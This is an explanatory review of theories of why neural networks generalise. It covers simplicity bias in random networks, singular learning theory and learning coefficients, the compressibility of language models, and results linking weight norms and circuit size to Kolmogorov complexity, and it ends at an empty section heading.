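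They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. As the counting argument predicts, a learner that picked uniformly among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. On simple targets, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

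Even at a standard deviation of 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls like 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what they found at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability fell like 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits. A slightly weaker bias can therefore leave a learner with mostly complex functions.

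By Bayes' rule, if the learner has to fit every training example, the functions that fit keep their relative prior probabilities and all others get a probability of zero. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random examples. This probability is called the likelihood. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for instance, has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged the likelihood over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level.

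The result predicted the complexity of the learned functions, and it agreed well with 1,000 training runs for each of several targets and training set sizes. It also explains the test errors. When the target is simple, functions of similar complexity have a high likelihood. At a standard deviation of 1, they also have a substantial prior, so training usually ends close to the target. At a standard deviation of 8, most of the prior is on complex functions that fit the training examples by chance and are wrong elsewhere. When the target is complex, a preference for simple functions does little to help either network generalise.

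Large starting weights also change how training proceeds, so comparing the two kinds of network does not isolate the effect of the prior. But the results agree with a calculation that involves no training, which makes the prior a much more likely explanation. The calculation uses the target function, so it cannot be used to predict the error on a task whose answers are unknown. It also assumes that training finds each function that fits the data with roughly the same probability as random sampling would, which is a separate claim about gradient descent.

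Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more tanh layers led to more test errors. On MNIST, larger weights also made random networks more likely to divide the inputs with many tangled boundaries. These systems are too big for the calculation with prior and likelihood, so the argument that the same explanation applies relies on their resemblance to the seven-bit network.

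### Short strings and a crude measure

The experiments show a bias towards functions that are simple by Lempel-Ziv compression and a few other measures. They do not establish a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, although the results have been described that way. The invariance theorem is of little use for strings of 128 bits, because the interpreter between two reference machines can easily be longer than that.

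This is still informative because Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv designed their measure decades earlier, without looking at what networks favour. A preference for strings with very few or very many 1s also doesn't fully explain the result. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used only targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, test error still rose with complexity.

Lempel-Ziv complexity detects repetition and misses most other regularities. It also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible for simple orderings. They found that their network did better than guessing even on some functions with the highest Lempel-Ziv complexity, as long as these were not truly random. The network therefore seems to be biased towards some regularities that the measure misses. Parity shows that the bias does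 not extend to every regularity that a short program can express.

Direct counting works only for tiny input spaces. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a formula for infinitely wide networks to estimate the probabilities of different labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity by how many images lie close to a point where the label changes. The more probable labellings were again simpler. But this measure is closer to smoothness than to program length, so the result is stronger evidence for some kind of simplicity bias than for a bias towards short programs.

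### How the architecture sets the bias

The chaotic tanh networks show that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce the bias. They evaluated random networks with two inputs on a grid and treated each network's outputs as a greyscale image. They measured the complexity of each image by how much of it consists of rapid waves, by the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

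| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low complexity at every depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activation | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Complexity close to the lowest levels for every activation |
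| Gating, which multiplies internal values with each other | Complexity rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

Doubling the input to a ReLU either doubles its output or leaves it at zero, so larger weights scale up the network's function without making it more irregular. With tanh, however, larger weights push the units onto the flat parts of the curve, where they act like switches, and many layers of these units can produce a very irregular function.

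Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. They built a network out of sine waves in which all frequencies are equally likely. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice because it lacks such a bias.

In their experiments, the complexity of a random network correlated strongly with its complexity after training, and a preference for higher complexity helped on some tasks. One was modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after a division. A very short program can compute this, but the answer jumps up and down as the inputs increase, so the function counts as complex when complexity is measured by rapid waves. On such a task, a bias towards smooth functions conflicts with a bias towards short programs.

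Engineers also kept ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections because networks with them worked on the data people cared about. Part of the match between the networks' bias and real tasks may therefore come from decades of trial and error. That would be a less surprising source than a universal preference for short programs, and it would weaken the comparison with Solomonoff's prior.

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, layer normalisation and residual connections favour simple functions, while attention, which multiplies internal values, should favour complex ones. Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can raise that complexity.

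*Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares trained transformers with plain networks on noisy data where the answer is the parity of a few input bits. It builds on another 2026 study, which found that transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn. That finding fits the results with random weights, but experiments on trained networks can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

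Mingard and colleagues propose that the simplicity bias explains why large networks generalise at all, and treat differences between architectures as a second-order question. Architecture seems to matter more than that for photographs. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, Inception improves on the fully connected network's test accuracy by almost as much as the fully connected network improves on guessing. Teney and colleagues add that a matching level of complexity is hardly sufficient for good generalisation, because random networks with different activation functions produce visibly different patterns that a single complexity score does not capture.

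## How redundancy among weights acts as a penalty on description length

A wide network computes a narrow network's function at a great many settings of its weights, because the incoming weights of a switched-off unit can take any value. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, points out that short programs have an advantage for the same reason. Suppose every program has to fill a 100-bit tape and all 2¹⁰⁰ tapes are equally likely. If a 50-bit program computes the function and the machine ignores the rest of the tape, the other 50 bits can be anything, so 2⁵⁰ tapes contain this program. Only 2⁴⁰ tapes contain a given 60-bit program. The two programs' shares of all tapes are 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰, the same as their weights in Solomonoff's prior. The argument therefore needs no explicit penalty on length, because a uniform choice among tapes already favours short programs.

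Redundant weights in a network correspond to the unused bits in a program. A solution is degenerate if its weights can change in some directions with little or no change in what the network computes. More degenerate solutions tend to fill a larger share of weight space. The −log₂ of that share is a penalty in bits that corresponds to program length.

Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones never changes the function. This degeneracy is the same at almost every setting of the weights, so it does little to favour one function over another. Dead units have more effect on which functions are favoured, because one solution may need fewer working units than another.

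### Two weights on a square

We can calculate such description lengths exactly for a network with two weights, a and b, that both lie between −1 and 1. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, so the squared error for an input of 1 is (ab)². The settings with an error below 0.0001 form a cross along the two axes, because if either weight is zero, the other can take any value. The cross fills about 5.6% of the square of possible settings, which corresponds to a description length of about 4 bits.

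Now suppose the network has two separate inputs, multiplies one by a and the other by b, and adds the results. If the inputs are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, its average squared error is a² + b². The settings with an error below 0.0001 form a small disc that fills about 0.008% of the square, so specifying the disc takes about 14 bits. Both networks have two weights and the same task, but the second needs both weights to be close to zero.

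| Error below | Cross, (ab)²: share of square | Cost | Disc, a² + b²: share of square | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6% | 4.2 bits | 0.0079% | 13.6 bits |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.79% | 7.0 bits | 0.000079% | 20.3 bits |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.10% | 9.9 bits | 0.00000079% | 26.9 bits |

### The learning coefficient and the free energy formula

The difference between the two networks grows as the tolerance shrinks. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning in models with degeneracy, describes this growth with two numbers. If V(ε) is the share of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum, then for small ε

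V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, so making the tolerance a hundred times smaller always requires another log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, so the same change requires half as many bits, 3.3, minus a small correction from the logarithm.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that if the loss near its minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. A model with ten weights has λ = 5 if the loss depends on all of them in this way, and λ = 4 if two of them don't affect the loss. Degeneracy lowers λ below half the number of weights.

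The learning coefficient matters because it determines how much a Bayesian learner loses by not knowing the right weights in advance. Such a learner starts with a prior over all settings and shifts probability towards those that predict the data well. Its free energy, F, is its total log loss on n examples, measured with natural logarithms. Watanabe's formula is

F = nL(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded.

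L(w₀) is the average loss of the best setting on the same examples, so the terms after it are the learner's regret. They arise, roughly, because n examples can hardly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than 1/n. The regret is then about −ln V(1/n), which the volume formula turns into λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant. Solomonoff's bound limits regret to a fixed number of bits, but here regret keeps growing with n because more data make it worthwhile to specify the weights more precisely. With a million examples and 1,000 weights, the λ ln n term is about 10,000 bits if there is no degeneracy, but only about 2,000 bits if λ is 100.

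The formula also implies a trade-off between accuracy and degeneracy. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than another, but a learning coefficient lower by 5. If we ignore the smaller terms, the less accurate solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 4,200, and the learner then switches to the more accurate one.

According to Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, the formula requires, among other things, that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution and that the loss be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Networks with ReLU units do not meet the second condition exactly. The formula also describes the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that its errors with finite data could be very large for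 networks with many weights, and that it requires the degeneracy to be exact. For example, a loss of a² + 10⁻¹²b² has λ = 1, the same as the disc, but a million examples barely constrain b, so the learner behaves as if λ were ½.

The formula also does not cover gradient descent. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says there is not yet a rigorous argument that the predictions for Bayesian learning hold for ordinary training.

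### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq's bound needs neither a fixed distribution of inputs nor unlimited data. His learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights. It predicts the label of each input in turn and sees the correct label after each prediction. For any reference setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε, the bound after N predictions is

learner's loss ≤ loss of w* + Nε + C(w*, ε).

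Both losses are expected totals in bits. The three terms on the right have the following meanings:

- The loss of w* measures how well this one setting would have predicted the same labels.
- Nε is the allowance for using near copies of w*, which may differ from it by up to ε bits on each prediction.
- C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of the box that these near copies fill. A setting counts as a near copy only if the logarithms of its probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

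The proof is the same as for the universal prior, except that the near copies' combined share of the box, 2⁻ᶜ, replaces a single program's weight. If C is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w* over 100,000 predictions, or 0.011 bits per prediction. A smaller ε lowers Nε but raises C. The bound holds for every choice of w* and ε, so we can use whichever pair gives the lowest total.

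Bushnaq's example of an out-of-distribution problem is a classifier that trains on pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. Watanabe's formula does not apply after this change, but Bushnaq's bound still does, because the near copies agree with w* on every input, including the indoor pictures.

This makes C larger. In the example with the cross, if some inputs can be ten times as large, the product ab has to be ten times closer to zero, which raises C from 4.2 to 7.0 bits. If w* is exactly right, C cannot be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), since a setting that is close on every input is also close on average. Bushnaq guesses the opposite at the end of the post, apparently by a slip. He leaves open how large C is for real networks.

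The guarantee is also useful only if some reference setting predicts well both outdoors and indoors, and it assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels. If the outdoor pictures do not distinguish a setting that is right indoors from one that is wrong there, the learner can lose much of its 1,100 bits just after the change, and it recovers by seeing the indoor labels. A network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot recover this way.

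### Exchanging programs for networks

The bound does not show that a function with a short program can be closely approximated by many different settings of the weights. Bushnaq proposes two conjectures about this, both comparing networks with programs on a universal computer with limited time and memory.

Under the first conjecture, a Bayesian learner that mixes programs predicts nearly as well as any setting w* of a network. Its extra loss is at most C(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus a term for tolerance and rounding. Under the second conjecture, a Bayesian learner that mixes settings of a network predicts nearly as well as any program. Its extra loss is at most the program's length, plus the information needed to specify the computer inside the network, plus Nε. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the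 reference machine.

Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to hold, because a computer can simulate a network to any precision. Troiani and Murfet have proved a closely related result for Solomonoff's prior, which has no limits on time or memory. They build a program that uses random bits to choose a small cell of weight space and then produces data from the network at the centre of that cell. As the program produces more data, it divides the cell further, fast enough that the errors add up to a fixed amount. The probability it gives to any data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability the Bayesian network gives.

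This program is part of Solomonoff's mixture, so Troiani and Murfet conclude that the universal prior's total loss is at most the network's free energy plus a constant. The constant depends on the length of the program, which includes a description of the network, but not on the data. Their proof assumes that the network's probabilities change smoothly with the weights and never fall below some positive minimum. The result shows that Solomonoff's prior does about as well as the network, but explaining generalisation requires the converse, that the network does about as well as short programs.

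That is the second conjecture, and Bushnaq thinks it is false for many architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable weights, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs. He had hoped that the conjecture would hold for any architecture that can simulate a computer, such as a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. The difficulty is that unused weights must not affect the computation, whatever their values. The machine never reads the unused bits on its tape, but in a network, some weights have to take particular values to stop the unused parts from interfering.

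In his attempted proofs, this kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were two, a 1,000-bit program would get a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Changing the reference machine adds the same number of bits to every program's length, but this factor adds more bits to long programs than to short ones. Short programs would still get more prior weight, but the network would need much more data to predict as well as a long program does.

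### Programs as points in a continuous space

Another way to compare the learning coefficient with program length is to study it for actual programs. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies, for each internal state and symbol read, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine running this noisy program samples each entry afresh whenever it needs it, so it sometimes misreads the program. Ordinary programs are the noise-free points in the space of noisy programs, and the loss varies smoothly between them. James Clift, Murfet and James Wallbridge used this construction in 2021 to study how a Bayesian learner would infer a program from examples.

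The main example in Murfet and Troiani's paper is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Its table has six rows with five possible changes each, or 30 in total. They work out the effect of each change on the six strings of one or two letters when the machine runs for two steps. For 24 of these changes, misreading the table that way once never causes a wrong answer. For instance, what the machine writes on the tape when it finds an A makes no difference, because it will accept the string anyway. The effects of the other six changes overlap, so the loss curves upwards in only four independent directions.

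Two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients, and a Bayesian learner increasingly prefers the one with the lower coefficient as the data accumulate. This supports Furman's view that the mechanism matters during learning, at least for a Bayesian learner.

A program can also have a low learning coefficient because it tolerates errors, even if it is not short. Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program still gives the right answers after any k misreadings among d noisy entries, its coefficient with respect to those entries is at most d / (2(k + 1)). For the 24 harmless changes, k is 1 and the limit is 6, compared with 12 for a program that corrects no errors. Correcting errors usually takes extra instructions, so the learner may select a longer program that tolerates errors over a shorter one that does not.

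The result also depends on the universal machine. If the machine recognised part of a program and looked up the answer in a stored table, the learning coefficient would not reflect that part's structure. The invariance theorem limits how much changing machines can affect Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the learning coefficient and find it unclear what such a theorem could establish.

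### Compressing language models

If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, rounding the weights should do little harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, develop this idea using minimum description length, the principle of choosing the model that minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and then the data given the model. In their setup, a sender transmits a setting of the weights, then the data in a code based on that setting. Settings with many near-equivalents get short codewords. They prove that if some setting matches the true distribution exactly, the message can be longer than the ideal one by only λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a bounded term. The same penalty appears in the free energy formula.

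A less formal argument applies to rounding the weights. If each of d weights can take only evenly spaced values, the spacing must be small enough that a grid cell fits inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε. Comparing volumes gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight for small ε, so a model with a higher learning coefficient λ should need more bits.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They looked for the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. They estimated the learning coefficient by letting the weights wander at random near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

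Over a large range of checkpoints, the relationship between the estimated coefficient and the rounding threshold was nearly linear (R² = 0.98). Other compression methods also worked less well when the coefficient was higher. The coefficient and the threshold both grew during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned, rather than starting from a complicated solution and steadily simplifying it.

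The correlation is good evidence that the estimates measure something real about redundancy. But many things change steadily during training, and two quantities that both rise will correlate even if neither explains the other. Urdshals and colleagues excluded some checkpoints from the straight-line fits. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true coefficients, which nobody knows for large transformers. The theory does not predict the slope of the line, because the formula for bits per weight applies to small tolerances and a loss increase of 0.5 is not small. The experiment did not test whether more compressible models generalise better.

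### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over the weights and on its parameter-function map, and Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they also apply to models that generalise badly. Skalse adds that classical theory already explains good generalisation with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data.

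Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 weights. Its constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. Given only the data point (1, 1), the constant function f(x) = 1 seems the most natural guess, but Skalse claims that the learner will prefer a more complicated function because its learning coefficient is lower.

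Murfet was not sure that this example works, and it seems not to. Whichever function is the true one, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to λ, whether its correct value is 0 or 1. The constant function and x⁴ therefore both have λ = 5/2, and the constant function has the higher multiplicity, which slightly favours it. But a simpler model proves Skalse's general point. Suppose a single weight t, between −2 and 2, gives the function (1 + t³)x². Near t = 0, which gives x², the loss grows like t⁶, so λ is 1/6. Near t = −1, which gives the zero function, the loss grows like (t + 1)², so λ is ½. The learning coefficient therefore ranks x² as simpler than the zero function.

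Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, while the learning coefficient measures the information needed to improve weights that are already almost right. The two are related but can differ. He then distinguished how models with more weights than data can generalise at all from why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question. It reduces the second to explaining why certain quantities, including the learning coefficient, are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed with this account, and Murfet conceded that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think it had solved more.

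They still disagree about where to look for the answer. Skalse prefers to study the parameter-function map directly. He thinks a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that assuming this makes the theory unnecessary for explaining generalisation. One commenter suggested proving the connection with an argument similar to Buzaglo and colleagues', since a network with more units than the task requires has extra free directions.

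Skalse expects singular learning theory to help explain sudden changes during training, such as the late change of mechanism in networks that learn modular addition. Murfet sees its main value in understanding these changes and how structure forms inside networks.

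## How small weights correspond to short programs and small circuits

Short programs may also have an advantage because they need smaller weights. Weight decay keeps weights small during training, and early stopping and noise can have similar effects. If compact solutions need less weight in total, this pressure works in their favour. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a precise version of this idea for one kind of transformer. For a function f that gives an answer on every input,

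min Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The sum over all the weights θᵢ is the weight norm. With p = 2, it is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalises. The minimum is over all networks of this kind that compute f, whatever their size, and δ is the smallest step between weight values. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

### Looping and fixed precision

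An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps. Musat's transformer repeats the same layer until one of its outputs signals a stop. Each pass also adds an empty position to the sequence, which serves as memory. With unlimited steps and memory, such a network can run any program. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering also loop in a sense, because they reuse the same weights for every word they produce.

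Fixed precision means that every weight is a multiple of δ and no larger than some maximum. This prevents a single weight from holding a whole program in its digits, which would be possible if weights could be any real number. It also means that each nonzero weight has size at least δ and adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so the norm divided by δᵖ is at least the number of nonzero weights. In the networks that Musat builds for long programs, almost all the nonzero weights have size δ. The smallest norm is then in effect a count of nonzero weights, which is why the choice of p makes no difference to the result.

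### From weights to a program and back

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has N nonzero weights. At most N of its units have a nonzero incoming weight, and we can delete the rest, so each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns. The program lists the number of nonzero weights in each row, and the column and value of each of those weights. A column number takes log₂ N bits, while the row counts and the values take only a constant number of bits per weight. We then add a fixed program that can simulate any network of this kind. The total is N log₂ N bits plus a constant multiple of N. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so N must be at least roughly K(f)/log₂ K(f).

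The second half turns a program into a network. A fixed-precision weight's value can store only a few bits, but its position can store more, since picking out one cell among a million takes 20 bits. Musat therefore stores the program as a pattern of nonzero weights in a large square matrix of mostly zeros.

The network reads this matrix one cell at a time, using two markers for the current row and column. Multiplying the matrix by the column marker selects a column. The network then subtracts δ from every entry of that column except the one in the marked row. Since the entries are all 0 or δ, the ReLU units set the others to zero, leaving only the marked cell's value. The markers advance with each pass until the network has copied the whole pattern into its memory. Another group of weights, which simulates a universal computer, decodes the pattern and runs the program.

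The reader needs about 11b nonzero weights for a matrix with b rows, and the universal computer needs a fixed number, whatever program it runs. As the program grows, both counts become negligible compared with the number of nonzero weights that store the pattern, so about K/log₂ K nonzero weights are enough in total.

For a program of about a million bits (2²⁰), the formula gives 2²⁰/20, or about 52,000 nonzero weights that carry 20 bits each. A program ten times as long needs about 450,000, or 8.6 times as many.

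These are limiting values, and real networks would approach them very slowly as programs get longer. For a million-bit program, the matrix dimensions in Musat's proof give about 387,000 stored weights, which carry fewer than three bits each. The proof's count comes within a factor of two of the formula only for programs of more than ten trillion bits. With a larger matrix of 4,500 rows, the pattern and its reader need only about 170,000 nonzero weights for the million-bit program, which is still three times the limiting value.

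The theorem holds for every choice of reference machine because the constant in the invariance theorem becomes negligible as K grows. For a simple function, that constant can be large relative to K, so the theorem gives little information about any particular simple function. It also does not guarantee the right order for two functions of nearly equal complexity.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* objects to using the weight norm as a measure of complexity, since a network whose weights are all 10 does not seem more complex than one whose weights are all 1. This is a good objection to measuring complexity by the norm of one trained network. Musat's theorem avoids it by using the smallest norm among all networks that compute the function. The first half of the proof applies to every network, so a small norm always implies that a short program exists. But a large norm does not rule out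 a short program, because another network with a much smaller norm may compute the same function.

### Weight decay at the best possible solution

Training with a penalty on the weight norm aims to minimise the loss plus λ times the norm. If we measure the loss in bits, this resembles minimum description length, with the loss as the length of the data's description and the penalty as the length of the model's. Ideally, the penalty would equal K(f) bits. The norm is smaller than K(f) by a factor of about log₂ K(f), so λ has to make up the difference. If the best total description takes about 2²⁰ bits, λ should be set so that each nonzero weight of size δ adds 20 bits to the penalty. A 2²⁰-bit program corresponds to about 52,429 such weights, so its penalty is about 2²⁰ bits, the same as its length.

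Musat proves that, with λ set in this way, the solution with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data almost optimally. The ratio of its total description length to the shortest possible one tends to 1 as the task becomes more complex. Setting λ requires only a rough estimate of that shortest length, because an error of a factor of two changes λ by only one part in 20.

A near-optimal compression can encode a different function from the one the shortest description gives. A program one per cent longer than a million-bit program has about 10,000 extra bits, and Solomonoff's prior gives it a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. The theorem also applies only to the smallest-norm solution, which no training procedure can reliably find. If an algorithm could always find the smallest norm that produces a given string, the theorem would let us estimate K closely for complex strings, which no algorithm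 can do.

Musat lists as a limitation that the paper proves nothing about training dynamics. The theorem therefore does not explain why weight decay can make a network generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Gradient descent also seems unlikely to find networks like those in the proof. Moving one stored weight to another cell changes the string that the network decodes, possibly into an unrelated program, so small improvements would not lead towards the right pattern.

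*LoopMTP (2026)* reports that the choice of weight decay changed the accuracy of looped language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by up to 53% in relative terms. The paper attributes this mainly to easier optimisation, since smaller weights make a layer more stable when the network applies it many times. This is a plausible alternative to an explanation based on program length, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

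### Random weights in looped networks

It would be natural to expect that a random distribution favouring small weights also favours short programs. Musat's preliminary results on this are negative. He considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are independent draws from one distribution, which may change with the size of the network. There are two cases:

- If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value tends to zero.
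- If the expected number approaches a finite limit, almost all the networks never produce any output.

The second case holds because a network can produce output only if some internal value has both a nonzero weight that writes to it and a nonzero weight that reads from it. As a limited number of nonzero weights is scattered over more positions, such a pair becomes rare. For example, with an expected 1,000 nonzero weights among a billion, the network has at most a 0.2% chance of ever producing output or halting.

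Assigning probabilities directly to functions, by dividing a function's probability by a fixed factor for each unit of its smallest norm, does not work because the probabilities add up to infinity for any fixed factor. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ, while their smallest norm grows only like K/log₂ K, so the penalty is too weak to offset the number of complex functions.

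These results do not contradict the sampling evidence, because that evidence came from networks without loops. They leave open whether looped networks with many nonzero random weights favour simple functions. Such a network has a large norm but could still compute a simple function if most of its weights were redundant. Musat's theorem and the volume arguments therefore describe separate advantages, neither of which implies the other.

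### Program length, circuit size and running time

Musat's theorem depends on looping. A network without loops needs a separate component for every step, which makes it more like a circuit. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that each operate once, and its size is the number of gates. A program with a loop can be short because it contains the repeated instructions only once, but an equivalent circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for every repetition.

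The difference between short programs and small circuits can affect what a learner predicts. Suppose each input has 32 bits, and the correct answer is one bit of the result of applying a simple scrambling rule a million times. The learner sees 1,000 examples, half of which have the answer 1. It could fit them by running the loop, or by listing the 500 inputs whose answer is 1 and returning 0 for everything else. Suppose the loop takes 1,000 bits to write, each round needs 500 gates, and the rule has no shortcut.

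| | Loop | List |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | About 1,000 bits | About 16,000 bits |
| Circuit size | About 500 million gates | About 16,000 gates |
| Running time | 1 million rounds | At most 500 comparisons |

The loop and the list both fit all the examples. A learner that minimises program length picks the loop, which is right about every new input. Minimising circuit size leads it to pick the list instead, which is right about half of them, and minimising running time also favours the list.

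This example is extreme because the loop runs for so long. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) argues that the smallest circuit usually has much of the statistical power of the shortest program. He expects the circuit to do worse mainly on tasks where the program's running time is much longer than its description.

Looping can also change which of two workable methods a network learns. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine long sequences of elements from a mathematical group. Standard transformers learned to combine many parts of the sequence in parallel, while looped ones learned to work through it in order, even when they had the positional information needed for the parallel method.

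### Small circuits in residual networks

Jacot relates circuits to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. No known method for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is much better than trying every circuit. Jacot shows that this problem has a more favourable structure for functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the allowed error can more than quadruple the number of gates. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because random sampling needs only four times as many samples to halve its error.

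In this regime, the average of many functions is as easy to approximate as the functions themselves, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the number of functions. The proof combines rough approximations of many of the functions with accurate approximations of a few. This result is a form of convexity. In a convex problem, repeated small improvements lead to the best solution, so there is some hope that gradient methods could find small circuits.

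To connect circuits with weights, Jacot adds up the absolute values of a network's weights, each multiplied by roughly how much it affects the output. If this sum is R, we can remove all but about R²/ε² connections and change the output by no more than about ε. For example, if R is 100 and ε is 0.1, about a million connections are enough, however large the original network was. We can then convert the remaining network into a circuit of similar size. Jacot also proves a result in the other direction by building a residual network from circuits that approximate a function.

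Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case, so 1,000 gates could become a million. Minimising the sum R therefore guarantees a circuit with no more than about the square of the smallest possible number of gates. Jacot suspects that such a large increase occurs only when the intermediate steps of the computation are very irregular. R also penalises functions that change abruptly, including some that very small circuits can compute.

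This result applies to networks without loops, so it is relevant to more of the networks in use than Musat's theorem is. But ordinary weight decay penalises a different quantity from R, and Jacot has not yet proved that gradient descent minimises R.

### Short formulas in a two-layer network

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified network with discrete weights in which the correspondence is exact. Sampling this network's weights at random favours short logical formulas. Each hidden unit checks for one combination of input bits, and its incoming weights are 1 for a bit that must be 1, −1 for a bit that must be 0, and 0 for a bit that does not matter. The number of nonzero weights in the first layer is therefore the number of conditions in the formula. For any function, the smallest first-layer norm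 among networks that compute it equals the length of the shortest such formula.

Mingard tested the effect of weight decay on networks with seven input bits. Training made random changes to the weights and accepted or rejected them according to the error and the norm of the weights. With weight decay, the network learned the parity of four of the bits perfectly and found the shortest formula, which has eight combinations. Weight decay improved test accuracy for the parity of up to four bits, but not for more than four.

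On the parity of all seven bits, more training data made the accuracy worse. Leaving out one of the 128 inputs shows why. The correct formula has 64 combinations of seven conditions each, or 448 conditions in total. If the missing answer is 1, leaving out its combination saves seven conditions. If the missing answer is 0, all seven neighbouring inputs have the answer 1, and a formula that wrongly gives 1 for the missing input can drop one condition from each of their combinations. Either way, a formula that is wrong about the missing input fits the other 127 examples with at most 441 conditions, so the shortest formula is always wrong about it.

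Parity is simple by the other two measures, program length and circuit size. A loop that flips a bit for every 1 in the input takes a few lines of code for inputs of any length, and a circuit for seven bits needs about 24 gates. A preference for short descriptions can therefore make predictions worse if the description language cannot express the task's regularity briefly.

*Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* gives a looser result for a broader class of networks, which use floating-point numbers and have unlimited running time. The size of such a network and the size of an equivalent set of logical rules are each at most a fixed power of the other, up to constants.

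### Designing a better penalty for transformers

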